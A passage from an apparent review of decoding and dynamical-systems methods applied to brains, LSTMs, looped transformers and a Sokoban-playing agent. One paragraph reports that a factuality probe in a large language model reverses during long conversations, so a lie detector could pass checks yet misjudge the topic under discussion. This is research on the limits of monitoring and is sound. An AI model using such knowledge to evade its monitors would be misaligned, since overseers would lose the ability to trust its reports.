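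Spaak and colleagues found a similar sequence when monkeys had to remember a location and then look at it. The code changed during and shortly after the cue and was stable from about a second after the cue appeared. The early changes occurred because different neurons became active at different times, as in the chain, and because some neurons changed the location they preferred. In the first experiment, 83 of 324 location-selective neurons changed their preferred location at some point in the trial. During the delay, only 10 of 189 did, about as many as expected by chance.

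The activity patterns for the remembered locations kept the same arrangement even when the code changed. In an experiment with eight locations, the distances between these patterns early in the cue period correlated at 0.91 with the distances during the delay. The rotating state has the same property, since its two possible positions are always the same distance apart. Stable distances therefore do not guarantee that a fixed decoder will work.

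### The dispute over working memory

According to the older account, neurons store a memory by continuing to fire. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* (Curtis and Sprague, 2021) reviews the evidence for it. Some prefrontal neurons fire for a particular remembered location throughout a delay of three or six seconds, and fire less before the animal makes an error. Small shifts in the population's activity also predict the direction of small errors in memory.

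Stokes (2015), in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*, proposes that temporary changes in the connections between neurons can hold a memory without continuous firing. In one experiment he cites, monkeys did an attention task while remembering a location. The activity specific to that location disappeared during the attention task and returned afterwards, even on trials when the monkeys remembered correctly. Stokes also argues that constant firing would waste energy. If he is right, activity should change over time, because each response alters the connections, which then alter the next response.

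Murray and colleagues object that a purely dynamic code is hard to use, because a downstream area would need different weights at each moment and a measure of elapsed time to choose between them. The delay in both their tasks was always three seconds, so a code readable only at the end would have been enough. They found a stable code anyway, which is good evidence that stability isn't just a response to unpredictable timing.

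Murray and colleagues also compared the recordings with four model circuits. A circuit with constant activity lacked the changes over time, while a chain and a randomly connected chaotic network lacked the stable plane. Only a circuit with a stable plane and changing activity in other directions reproduced both, but they had designed it to do so.

Later work has mostly tried to combine the two accounts. *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a distracting stimulus changes the prefrontal code, while a subspace of a few dimensions keeps the memory in a constant form. The researchers found that subspace with an optimisation algorithm, but Murray and colleagues warn that searches of this kind can find stability even in a chaotic network if they use timing information, much as one can in the chain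 with the weights (1, 1, 1). Murray and colleagues' own method ignores timing, which makes its result more convincing. *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory* (Wolff, Jochim and colleagues, 2020) reports that the overall state of human brain waves changed during a delay while the coding scheme for a remembered orientation stayed the same.

The recordings are therefore evidence for a code that changes early and then has a large stable component. They don't show whether neurons' firing or the connections between them store the memory, because a decoder uses only the firing.

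The weights of an ordinary recurrent network stay fixed after training, so all of its memory is in the vectors it passes to the next step. The closest thing to a silent memory is what an LSTM's cell state holds while the output gate is closed, and a decoder applied to the cell state can still read it.

### Subject and verb in an LSTM

The clearest documented transfer of the method to an artificial recurrent network is in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which cites King and Dehaene for the matrix and describes the approach as inspired by cognitive neuroscience. Two of its five authors, Hupkes and Zuidema, had helped develop diagnostic classifiers.

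The network was an existing language model, an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word. English verbs agree in number with their subjects, so the model should assign a higher probability to "greet" than to "greets" after "the boys near the car". To do this, it has to retain the information that "boys" is plural while processing "car", which is singular. Linguists call an intervening noun with the opposite number an attractor.

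Giulianelli and colleagues first trained decoders on all the words of a sentence together to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They used the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates of each layer, and scored separately the sentences for which the model went on to prefer the correct verb and those for which it didn't:

| Decoded from | Correct verb preferred | Wrong verb preferred |
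|---|---|---|
| First layer, cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Second layer, hidden state | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Second layer, cell state | 0.91 | 0.65 |

These are average accuracies over time steps. The gap in the second layer suggests that the decoders pick up information related to the model's choice, although difficult sentences might lower both scores for separate reasons.

Decoding accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and lower in between. The model usually chose the right verb, so it must have retained the subject's number throughout, and Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it stored the number in a different format between the two words. They therefore trained a separate decoder at each time step and tested every decoder at every step. Their sentences had five words between the subject and the verb, and the third was an attractor.

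For correctly processed sentences, decoders trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly to other time steps. Decoders trained on the words in between transferred well to one another, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The decoder trained on the word after the attractor worked best across the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the LSTM represents number in two formats, a short-term "surface" format around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" format for the words that follow.

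The matrix is evidence that something changes after the subject, but its scores are accuracies, which depend on the decoder's threshold. The type of word differs at each step, and this may shift all the activity, moving the decoder's outputs past the threshold without changing how number is coded. Reporting the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would have distinguished such a shift from a change in coding.

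For wrongly processed sentences, decoding accuracy was already lower at the subject and the next word, before any attractor. After the attractor it fell below chance. Accuracy reliably below 50% means that the activity still carries information about number, but with the wrong sign, although Giulianelli and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of information. A model that had replaced the subject's number with the attractor's would produce this result and then choose the wrong verb.

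Because the errors appeared early, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped the network after the subject, applied their decoders to the hidden and cell states of both layers, and changed the activities slightly to move the decoders' outputs towards the correct answer. For a linear decoder, this means adding its weight vector to the activities, scaled in proportion to the decoder's error. The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

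| Test sentences | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 41 natural sentences | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| 369 nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The nonsense variants replace words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The intervention produced only three more correct answers on natural sentences, so the 18 extra correct answers on the variants are stronger evidence. The effect also persisted inside the network, where decoders scored better at later steps, including on the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not altered directly. The model's predictions for other words barely changed. These results are evidence that the network uses at least some of the information the decoders extract. The intervention isn't a practical way to improve the model, because it used the correct answer for each sentence.

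Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, including Hupkes and Dehaene, explained much of the matrix in a follow-up study of the same language model, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They found one unit in the second layer that stores plural subjects over long distances and another that stores singular ones. While an attractor passes, the forget gates of these units stay open and their input gates stay nearly closed, so their cell content hardly changes. Setting the plural unit to zero lowered accuracy from 92% to 48% on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet".

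Lakretz and colleagues trained decoders to read the subject's number from activity at the subject, then tested them on later words. Decoders that used the cell activity of either number unit alone worked throughout the sentence. A decoder that used all the other units worked for a few words, but its AUC fell to about zero at the second noun, the attractor. Those units represent the number of the latest noun, and the test included only sentences in which the second noun had the opposite number to the subject, so the decoder was wrong every time. With an equal mix of matching and opposite nouns, it would have scored near chance. An AUC near zero can therefore occur when units represent a different variable that happens to be opposite to the decoded one in the test data.

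The two number units correspond to the constant third unit in the rotating example. A decoder trained on the whole population's activity at the subject also relies on the many units that track the latest noun. This could explain why Giulianelli and colleagues' subject decoders transferred poorly even though the same network held a stable memory.

### Loops, training and conversations

Several studies since 2025 have compared activity across time in newer systems, though not always with decoders. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained recurrent networks on a series of tasks and correlated their population activity across time within a trial and across stages of training. When the networks learned one task after another without review, their activity on an earlier task became nearly uncorrelated with their original activity on it. Replaying old tasks preserved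 more of the similarity. Low correlation doesn't prove that a fixed readout would fail, since the prefrontal activity that Murray and colleagues studied also changed strongly while the stable plane they found remained.

Looped transformers make language models recurrent again by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, with each pass starting from the activity the last one produced. This activity can repeat in a cycle. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) found a cycle of four states in one such model, with an average cosine of about 0.95 between activity at one pass and four passes later. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reported more complicated orbits in a larger language model. In models like these, a decoder trained on one pass could fail on the next, then work again when the cycle returns to the same state.

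Training can also determine whether a code persists from one pass to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) followed the concept "Italy" through the model Ouro as it completed a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The concept was present before and after the boundary between two loops, but only about a tenth of its value in the later state had carried across in its original direction. Ouro's training requires the activity at the end of every loop to predict the next word directly, so the model has to convert its contents into that form each time. In a second looped model without this requirement, content computed by the second or third pass remained readable through all 16 passes.

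*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested decoders across the turns of a conversation in Gemma 3, a transformer with 27 billion parameters. The researchers trained a linear decoder to tell whether a yes-or-no answer was factually correct. They included prompts that told the model to give opposite answers, so that the decoder couldn't succeed just by predicting the model's answer. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras.

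The decoder's score on each question was its output for the true answer minus its output for the false answer. Like the AUC, this difference is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to both answers. For general science questions, the scores stayed positive throughout the conversations. For questions about the topic of conversation, they became negative, so the decoder rated false answers as more factual than true ones. When the model played two sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the scores switched between positive and negative as it changed roles.

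A rotation of the whole code can't explain this, because it would have reversed the general questions too. The model's representation of particular answers changed, and so did its behaviour, with accuracy on the chakra questions falling from 78% to zero. Lampinen and colleagues think the activity reflects the role the model is playing, and a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. A lie detector trained on short prompts could therefore pass every check on general knowledge late in a conversation and still give the wrong result on the topic under discussion.

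## From decoded variables to network dynamics

A decoder can show what a hidden state contains at one moment, but not how the network will change it. Suppose a decoder reads the values 1, 2 and 3 from each of two networks on successive steps. One network adds each input to a running total and receives 1, 1 and 1. The other copies only its current input and receives 1, 2 and 3. If the input then drops to 0, the first network stays at 3 and the second falls to 0. This difference comes from their update rules, which have the form h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)).

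Researchers know the exact rule for how an artificial network's state changes over time. But a network of 1,000 units can have a million recurrent weights, and reading through them explains very little. It is better to find the states where the network nearly stops changing and study how it behaves around them.

### Fixed points and slow points

A fixed point is a hidden state h* that the update leaves unchanged for a given input, so f(h*, x) = h*. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a general way to find such points in trained networks. For a network that updates in steps, the method holds x constant and minimises

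q(h) = ½ |f(h, x) − h|².

This quantity is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. It is zero only at a fixed point. If q is very small but not zero, h is a slow point, where the state may drift too little during a task for the drift to matter.

Minimising q finds both stable fixed points, which attract nearby states, and unstable ones, including saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable ones. Because q can have many minima, Sussillo and Barak start the search from many states that the network visits during normal operation.

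The fixed points of a single unit with the rule h(t) = tanh(1.5 h(t−1) + x(t)) show how it can store the sign of the last strong input pulse. Without input, the unit has three fixed points, at −0.86, 0 and 0.86. At 0 the slope of the rule is 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half at every step. At the outer two points the slope is 0.39, so small deviations shrink quickly. If the unit is at 0.86, a pulse of −1 takes it to 0.28, and it then returns to 0.86. A pulse of −2 takes it to −0.61, and it then settles at −0.86. A pulse changes the stored sign only if it pushes the unit past the unstable point at 0.

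### Eigenvalues and memory times

With many units, the slope becomes a matrix J, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j says how much unit i's next activity changes for a small change in unit j's current activity. A small deviation δ from a fixed point then follows the linear rule

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t).

An eigenvector of J is a direction in which this rule only stretches or shrinks the deviation, by a factor called the eigenvalue, λ. After n steps the factor is λⁿ. The deviation falls to 37% of its size (a factor of 1/e) after

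τ = −1 / ln |λ| steps,

which serves as a memory time.

| Size of λ | Memory time in steps | Left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 90% |
| 1 | unlimited | 100% |

Deviations grow if |λ| is above 1, and they rotate if the eigenvalues are a complex pair. The two rotating units in the example of decoding across time have eigenvalues of size 1 with an angle of 30 degrees, so their pattern turns by 30 degrees at every step and never fades. We can therefore compute the right decoder for every step by rotating the first one, instead of training a new decoder each time.

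A network with a short memory time can still retain information. The single unit above has a memory time of only 1.1 steps at its stable points, yet it can store a sign forever, because the sign is encoded by which of these points it settles at. An eigenvalue near 1 is necessary to store a quantity that can take any value within a range.

A GRU moves each unit by (1 − z) × (candidate − old activity), so with z = 0.99 the step is a hundredth of the gap and q is 10,000 times smaller than with z = 0. A threshold on q that is selective in a simple tanh network could therefore accept almost any state of a GRU. It is safer to compare the drift with the length of the task. For an LSTM, the search has to include the cell state as well as the hidden state.

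### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak tested the method on networks whose solutions nobody had designed. One had 1,000 units and three inputs, each of which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to show the sign of the latest pulse on the corresponding input. This requires eight memories, one for each combination of signs. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction each. The last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

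To test whether the network used a saddle to switch memories, they varied the size of one pulse between 0 and 1. Larger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, and large enough ones pushed it across to the other memory, much as pulses of −1 and −2 have different effects on the single unit.

A second network, with 200 units, had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. Each input value created its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation. The eigenvalues of the linearized dynamics at that point accurately predicted the wave's frequency, even though the network's activity stayed far from it.

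The third network had to report the average of the last two input pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Its memory was imperfect because its state drifted along the sheet, but this drift took far longer than the roughly 30 seconds of a trial. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights, the drift became faster but the sheet remained recognisable.

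All three tasks were deliberately simple, and the input was constant or absent most of the time. Sussillo and Barak left the analysis of continuously changing inputs as an extension.

### Motion and colour in the prefrontal cortex

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) used fixed points to explain recordings from the brains of two monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots for 750 milliseconds, then reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. A cue indicated which to report. Motion and colour varied independently, so the monkeys had to ignore the one that was not cued. The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, an area involved in choosing eye movements. They consisted of 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that each combined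 several neurons, mostly recorded in separate sessions.

Single neurons responded to mixtures of choice, motion, colour and context. To separate these at the level of the population, Mante and colleagues used a procedure called targeted dimensionality reduction:

1. Average the activity in each condition, find its principal components, and keep the first 12 to reduce noise.
2. Fit each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of choice, motion, colour and context.
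3. Collect all the neurons' weights for motion into one vector, which gives the direction in which motion shifts the population, and do the same for the other variables.
4. Make the directions perpendicular to one another.

The fit is an encoder because it predicts activity from variables, so its directions are activation patterns, not decoder weights. The last step, which makes the axes perpendicular, can assign part of one variable's effect to another. If choice shifts two neurons along (1, 0) and motion shifts them along (0.6, 0.8), the perpendicular motion axis is (0, 1), and the 0.6 component of the motion effect is counted as choice. In one of the two monkeys, the colour and choice directions were so similar that little of the colour signal remained on the colour axis. Mante and colleagues could not determine how this monkey selected colour information.

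The results were clearer for motion in both monkeys and for colour in the other monkey. Activity moved gradually along the choice axis as evidence accumulated. Motion and colour also shifted it along their own axes, almost as strongly when they were irrelevant as when they were relevant. Strong irrelevant motion shifted activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, although only the relevant motion had much effect on the choice. This is good evidence that the brain does not filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

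### Line attractors and the selection vector

Mante and colleagues looked for another explanation by training a recurrent network on the same problem. The network received noisy motion and colour signals along with the context, and its output had to be +1 or −1 at the end. Its activity resembled the monkeys' in most respects, but the sideways shifts lasted until the dots disappeared, whereas in the monkeys they faded earlier.

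With the motion and colour inputs switched off, the network had a row of nearly fixed points in each context. Each row formed a line attractor, along which the network could store the accumulated evidence, with a stable point at each end for one of the two choices. Motion and colour pulses both pushed the state some way along this line. The state then slid back if the pulse was irrelevant and moved further if it was relevant.

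Two units are enough to reproduce this effect. Let the first give the position along the line and let the second fade by half at every step:

h₁(t) = h₁(t−1) + k h₂(t−1), h₂(t) = 0.5 h₂(t−1).

Any state with h₂ = 0 is a fixed point, so the line attractor runs along the first axis. Suppose that k is 0.5 in the motion context and −0.5 in the colour context, and that a motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state.

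| Steps after a motion pulse | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Eventually | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The pulse has the same immediate effect in both contexts, and a decoder could read it from the second unit in either. But the pulse has a lasting effect on the choice only in the motion context.

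The final position can be calculated without running the network. The sum h₁ + 2k h₂ stays constant from step to step, and it equals h₁ once h₂ has faded. A pulse i therefore ends up moving the state along the line by s·i, where s = (1, 2k) is the selection vector. For a larger network, s is the left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 1 (sJ = s), scaled so that s·i is the distance along the line. Here s is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context, so a colour pulse of (1, −1) moves the state by 0 in the motion context and by 2 in the colour context, the reverse of a motion pulse.

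J changes between contexts even though the network's weights don't, because J also depends on the units' activity. In a simple tanh network, J = DU, where U holds the recurrent weights and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes 1 − h². The context input can drive a unit's activity h close to 1 or −1, where the slope is almost zero and the unit barely responds to other units. This effectively switches some pathways off and leaves others on.

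### Changed inputs or changed dynamics

A different mechanism can produce the same movement along the choice axis. In this version, k stays at 0.5 in both contexts, so s is always (1, 1), and the context changes the motion pulse from (1, 1) to (1, −1) when colour is relevant. Then s·i is again 2 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context, and the first unit goes through the same values as in the table.

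Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, express the choice between these mechanisms as an identity. If Δ is the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts and a bar marks their average, then

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

The first term is the contribution of the changed input, and the second is the contribution of the changed selection vector. In the example, each mechanism makes one term equal to 2 and the other equal to 0. Real networks can combine the two mechanisms in any proportion.

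Targeted dimensionality reduction may not detect a change in the input. For example, the network could have a third unit that increases by 3 after every motion pulse in both contexts and doesn't influence the other two units. If a researcher fits one motion direction to both contexts, the opposite effects on the second unit cancel out, and the effect on the first is attributed to choice. Only the third unit then defines the motion axis, so motion looks equally strong along that axis in both contexts. The monkeys' nearly constant motion signal is therefore compatible with an input that changes between contexts along other directions.

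Pagan and colleagues demonstrated this by building networks that used the two mechanisms in different proportions. All of these networks produced trajectories similar to those in the recordings. When the researchers trained 1,000 networks in the usual way, most relied mainly on a changed selection vector. Training found only some of the solutions that fit the data, so a trained network's solution is weak evidence about the brain's.

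Pagan and colleagues identified a further problem with the choice of coordinates in the original analysis of the trained network. A researcher can describe a tanh network by the activities h or by the sums a that the units receive before the tanh. An input with weights w shifts a by w in every context, but it shifts h by Dw, where D depends on the context. Mante and colleagues used a, so they could not have detected a changed input. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with h and still found that a changed selection vector dominated in trained networks.

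Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, studied networks with very simple recurrent weights. In a rank-one network, U = m nᵀ, so each unit receives the same weighted sum of activities, n·h, multiplied by its own entry in m. They found that such a network can solve the task only by changing its inputs. Its selection vector can't change because the Jacobian for h, D m nᵀ, has n as its left eigenvector in every context. Changing the selection vector requires weights of higher rank, and Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network that solves the task only by changing its selection vector.

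The same algebra shows that the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. In terms of a, the rank-one network's Jacobian is m nᵀ D. The selection vector is then Dn, which changes with context, while the input w stays constant. The total effect of a pulse, n·Dw, is the same in both descriptions, but the context effect now comes entirely from the selection vector instead of entirely from the input. A "changed input" in this sense can therefore occur even when the signal arriving from another brain area stays the same.

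### Evidence from rats and monkeys

Pagan and colleagues tested their account on rats, which heard a 1.3-second series of clicks from the left and right, some high-pitched and some low. Depending on the context, the rats had to turn towards the side with more clicks or choose a side according to which pitch was more common. The clicks came at random but precisely known times, so they could estimate how a single click affected activity along the choice axis.

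The timing of this effect distinguishes some of the mechanisms. In the two-unit example, if the context changes either the selection vector or the input at right angles to the line, the difference between contexts along the line is 0 immediately after the pulse, then 1, then 1.5, and approaches 2. If the context instead changes the input along the line, for instance from (2, 0) to (0, 0), the difference is 2 immediately and stays at 2.

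In recordings of 3,495 neurons from seven rats, some differences between contexts appeared at once and others grew gradually. The timing varied between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat, although all the animals performed well. This variation should also affect behaviour, because if the difference grows gradually, a click just before the decision has too little time to show any effect of context. Pagan and colleagues measured the neural timing with clicks from the first half of the trial and the behavioural effect with clicks from the second half. As they had predicted, the two measures were strongly correlated (r = −0.73). The correlation is negative because one measure runs forwards from a click and the other backwards from the decision.

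Because the clicks are separate, this is convincing evidence that individuals solve the task differently. It doesn't show which animals change their selection vectors, since the recordings don't measure s directly and a change in the input at right angles to the line has the same timing as a change in s.

Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, returned to the monkey data and fitted the dynamics directly. Their models had the form

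x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where x is a vector of 16 to 18 hidden variables that reproduces the recorded activity, and u holds the motion and colour inputs, which the fit also had to infer. In one version only the recurrent matrix A could change with context, and in another only B, which determines where the inputs enter. The two fitted almost equally well. A version in which neither could change was much worse, and letting both change brought no improvement. The version with changing inputs needed only modest changes: irrelevant motion was about 38% weaker than relevant motion, and irrelevant colour about 22% weaker.

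They also fitted the models to a trained network whose inputs were known to be constant across contexts. Both versions again fitted equally well, even though one was definitely wrong, so a good fit can't identify the mechanism. But the wrong version needed an implausibly large number of hidden variables and extreme parameter values. Neither version had these problems on the monkey data.

The fits also suggest that a single line attractor is too simple to describe the monkeys' cortex. In the fitted models, 35% to 55% of the eigenvalues were larger than 0.8, corresponding to memory times above 224 milliseconds, compared with 20% to 22% for the trained network. Evidence first entered directions that rotated and faded quickly, and only later reached slower ones that didn't rotate. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*,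 also found two phases, but with the rotation second. Both accounts imply that one fixed choice axis misses part of the process. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* handles such changes in a trained network by finding separate subspaces for different periods of the task.

An experiment could distinguish the two versions by briefly pushing the activity and recording what follows. In simulations by Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, the effect of the push grew before fading if the context changed A, but faded from the start if the context changed B.

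### Inferring a circuit

Eigenvalues describe how the state moves without identifying the connections responsible. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, fit a small circuit whose nodes have known roles and interact with one another. For the motion and colour task it has eight nodes: two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The activity y of the full population is a mixture of the activities x of the nodes:

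y = Qx, where dx/dt = −x + [w_rec x + w_in u]₊.

The brackets replace negative values with zero. Each column of Q is the pattern of population activity that corresponds to one node. w_rec holds the connections between nodes, and w_in holds the connections from the task's inputs to the nodes. The fit has to reproduce both the recorded activity and the choices.

Langdon and Engel first applied this to a trained network of 50 units, where the small circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity. In this circuit, the node for each context inhibited the sensory nodes for the feature irrelevant in that context. They had fit the circuit using only activity and choices, so they could check it against the network's actual weights, W. If the circuit is right, QᵀWQ should resemble w_rec, and the two correlated at 0.89.

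They then changed the network's weights to test whether its behaviour would change as the circuit predicted. To alter the connection from node j to node i, they added a multiple of qᵢqⱼᵀ to W, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the nodes' columns of Q. This makes small coordinated changes to many of the network's connections. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made the network respond to colour when it should have used only motion. Weakening the connection from "red" to "right" reduced the number of rightward choices in the colour context. These results are much stronger evidence for the inferred circuit than its fit to the activity.

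Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks and regard it as a local linear description of the same inhibition. This is plausible, because inhibition that pushes units into a range where they stop responding also changes the Jacobian.

Langdon and Engel disagree more with the earlier work about how strongly the network represents irrelevant motion. A linear decoder found irrelevant motion represented as strongly as relevant motion, but it was suppressed along the circuit's motion axis. Pushing the activity along the decoder's axis hardly affected choices, while an equal push along the circuit's axis changed them considerably. They conclude that the decoder had found information with little relevance to behaviour. However, they pushed along the decoder's weights, which may differ from the pattern in which the activity varies with motion, and this difference could explain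 part of the weak effect.

The circuit fitted to the monkey recordings again suppressed irrelevant motion and colour. The suppression was weaker on error trials, which fits the idea that it helps the monkeys choose correctly. The same method found much less suppression with w_rec set to zero, so the conclusion depends on whether the model includes recurrent connections. The circuit also receives the same inputs in both contexts, so all the selection must happen within it. Its good fit to the monkey data doesn't rule out inputs that change with context, which Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found equally plausible.

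### Text and random inputs

Fixed-point analysis has also been useful for networks that process language. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which networks trained to classify the sentiment of text accumulated their inputs along line attractors. Position along such a line can represent a running score that positive words raise and negative words lower. But each word is a new input, and no word corresponds to an absence of input. The researcher therefore has to choose a constant input for the fixed-point search, such as the average over all words, and the fixed points depend on that choice.

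Torre and colleagues found a case in which the fixed points explain very little. They trained networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks received random noise at each step. Without the noise, the activity always settled at the same point, not at a different one for each hidden state. Sussillo and Barak's network, by contrast, had a stable fixed point for each of its eight memories.

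With the noise, the network's state moved around a closed loop, slowly through regions that corresponded to different outputs and quickly between them. Noise that averages zero can have this effect because the units are nonlinear and set negative sums to zero. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 therefore gives an average activity of 0.5, while a constant input of 0 gives 0. Replacing the noise with its average thus creates a different dynamical system.

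To find what triggered the crossings, Torre and colleagues examined short runs from many places on the loop, then examined the network weights. In a network that imitated a two-state model, two groups of three units became active at the start of a crossing, one group for each direction. Larger populations accumulated the noise and drove these units. Silencing one group, or removing the noise from the population that drove it, kept the network's activity in its current region. Doubling the group's activity made the network's activity overshoot the next region. The same changes to other units did not disrupt the switching.

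## Decoding plans and beliefs in recurrent agents

An agent chooses actions that change its later inputs. Researchers have studied one recurrent agent, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in unusual detail. They decoded its future moves, altered them by changing its activity, and eventually found weights that produce them.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies usually have an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

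The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three layers of convolutional LSTMs. Each layer's state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 hidden units and 32 cell-state values per square. Each update combines the activity at a square with that of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. The values of the same unit at every square form a map of the board, called a channel. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

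The DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning, so it has no built-in model for predicting the consequences of its actions. Yet it solves more levels when it gets extra ticks before its first move, which suggests that it uses them to plan. The agent doesn't need to remember past events, because the whole board is visible and the game has no randomness, so researchers decode its future actions instead.

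### Decoding future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded two variables for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each variable can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels come from watching the rest of the game.

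Their smallest decoder was linear and used only the 32 cell-state values at the square it was predicting. It chose among five labels, so it had 5 × 32 = 160 parameters. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 games from other levels. Most squares have the label "never", so they measured performance with macro F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of the proportion of the decoder's answers for that class that are right and the proportion of the class's members that it finds. Macro F1 averages this over the classes. If 90% of squares are "never", a decoder that always gives that answer has a macro F1 of only 0.19.

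The decoders did far better on the network's activity than on the raw board. Giving the decoders a 3 × 3 patch of squares considerably improved the raw-board baseline but hardly improved decoding from network activity. This suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at that square. But the baseline was rather weak, because it covered at most nine squares, while repeated convolutions can bring in information from much further away. An untrained DRC would be a stricter control. Bush and colleagues do have other evidence that training matters. They tested the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training, and found that decoding scores rose along with the number of extra levels it could solve when given time to think.

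They also tracked the decoded moves from tick to tick. In 1,000 games they held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks with the board unchanged. The decoders' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. Plotted as arrows on the board, the predictions formed paths between boxes and targets. Several paths grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some examples the agent replaced a blocked path with a longer one that worked.

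### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the decoder's weight vector for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

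| Layer | Agent's route, decoder vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Part of this effect may come from blocking the short route. But the researchers specified a direction at only one square of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. The success of random vectors on the agent's route varied greatly between sets, with standard deviations above 30 points, so the contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer.

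Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test. They trained their own DRC and intervened at 24,000 points in difficult standard levels, where simply pushing each box to the nearest target often fails. They also changed the intervention. If p is the decoder's weight vector for a direction and h is the activity, they made the smallest change that raises the decoder's output p·h to a chosen value α:

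h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p·h) / |p|².

For example, if p = (1, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 11, the output starts at 1. The formula adds 2p, which gives h′ = (3, 4) and an output of 11. Bush and colleagues added p only once, which would give an output of 6 here, and they also set the outputs for the other directions to zero.

| Decoded variable | F1 score | Interventions that worked | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
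| Direction of box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if at least one alternative direction works without obviously trapping a box. This is lenient, but it allows for the agent's tendency to resist pushes that would ruin the level. When the researchers stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan.

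The next box to move was slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but intervening on it had even less effect, so decoding scores are a poor guide to what drives behaviour. The weak effect of intervening on the agent's direction seems to contradict the success rates above 90% in the earlier experiment. The results probably differ because the agent was walking freely in the handmade levels, while in hard levels the planned pushes often determine where it goes.

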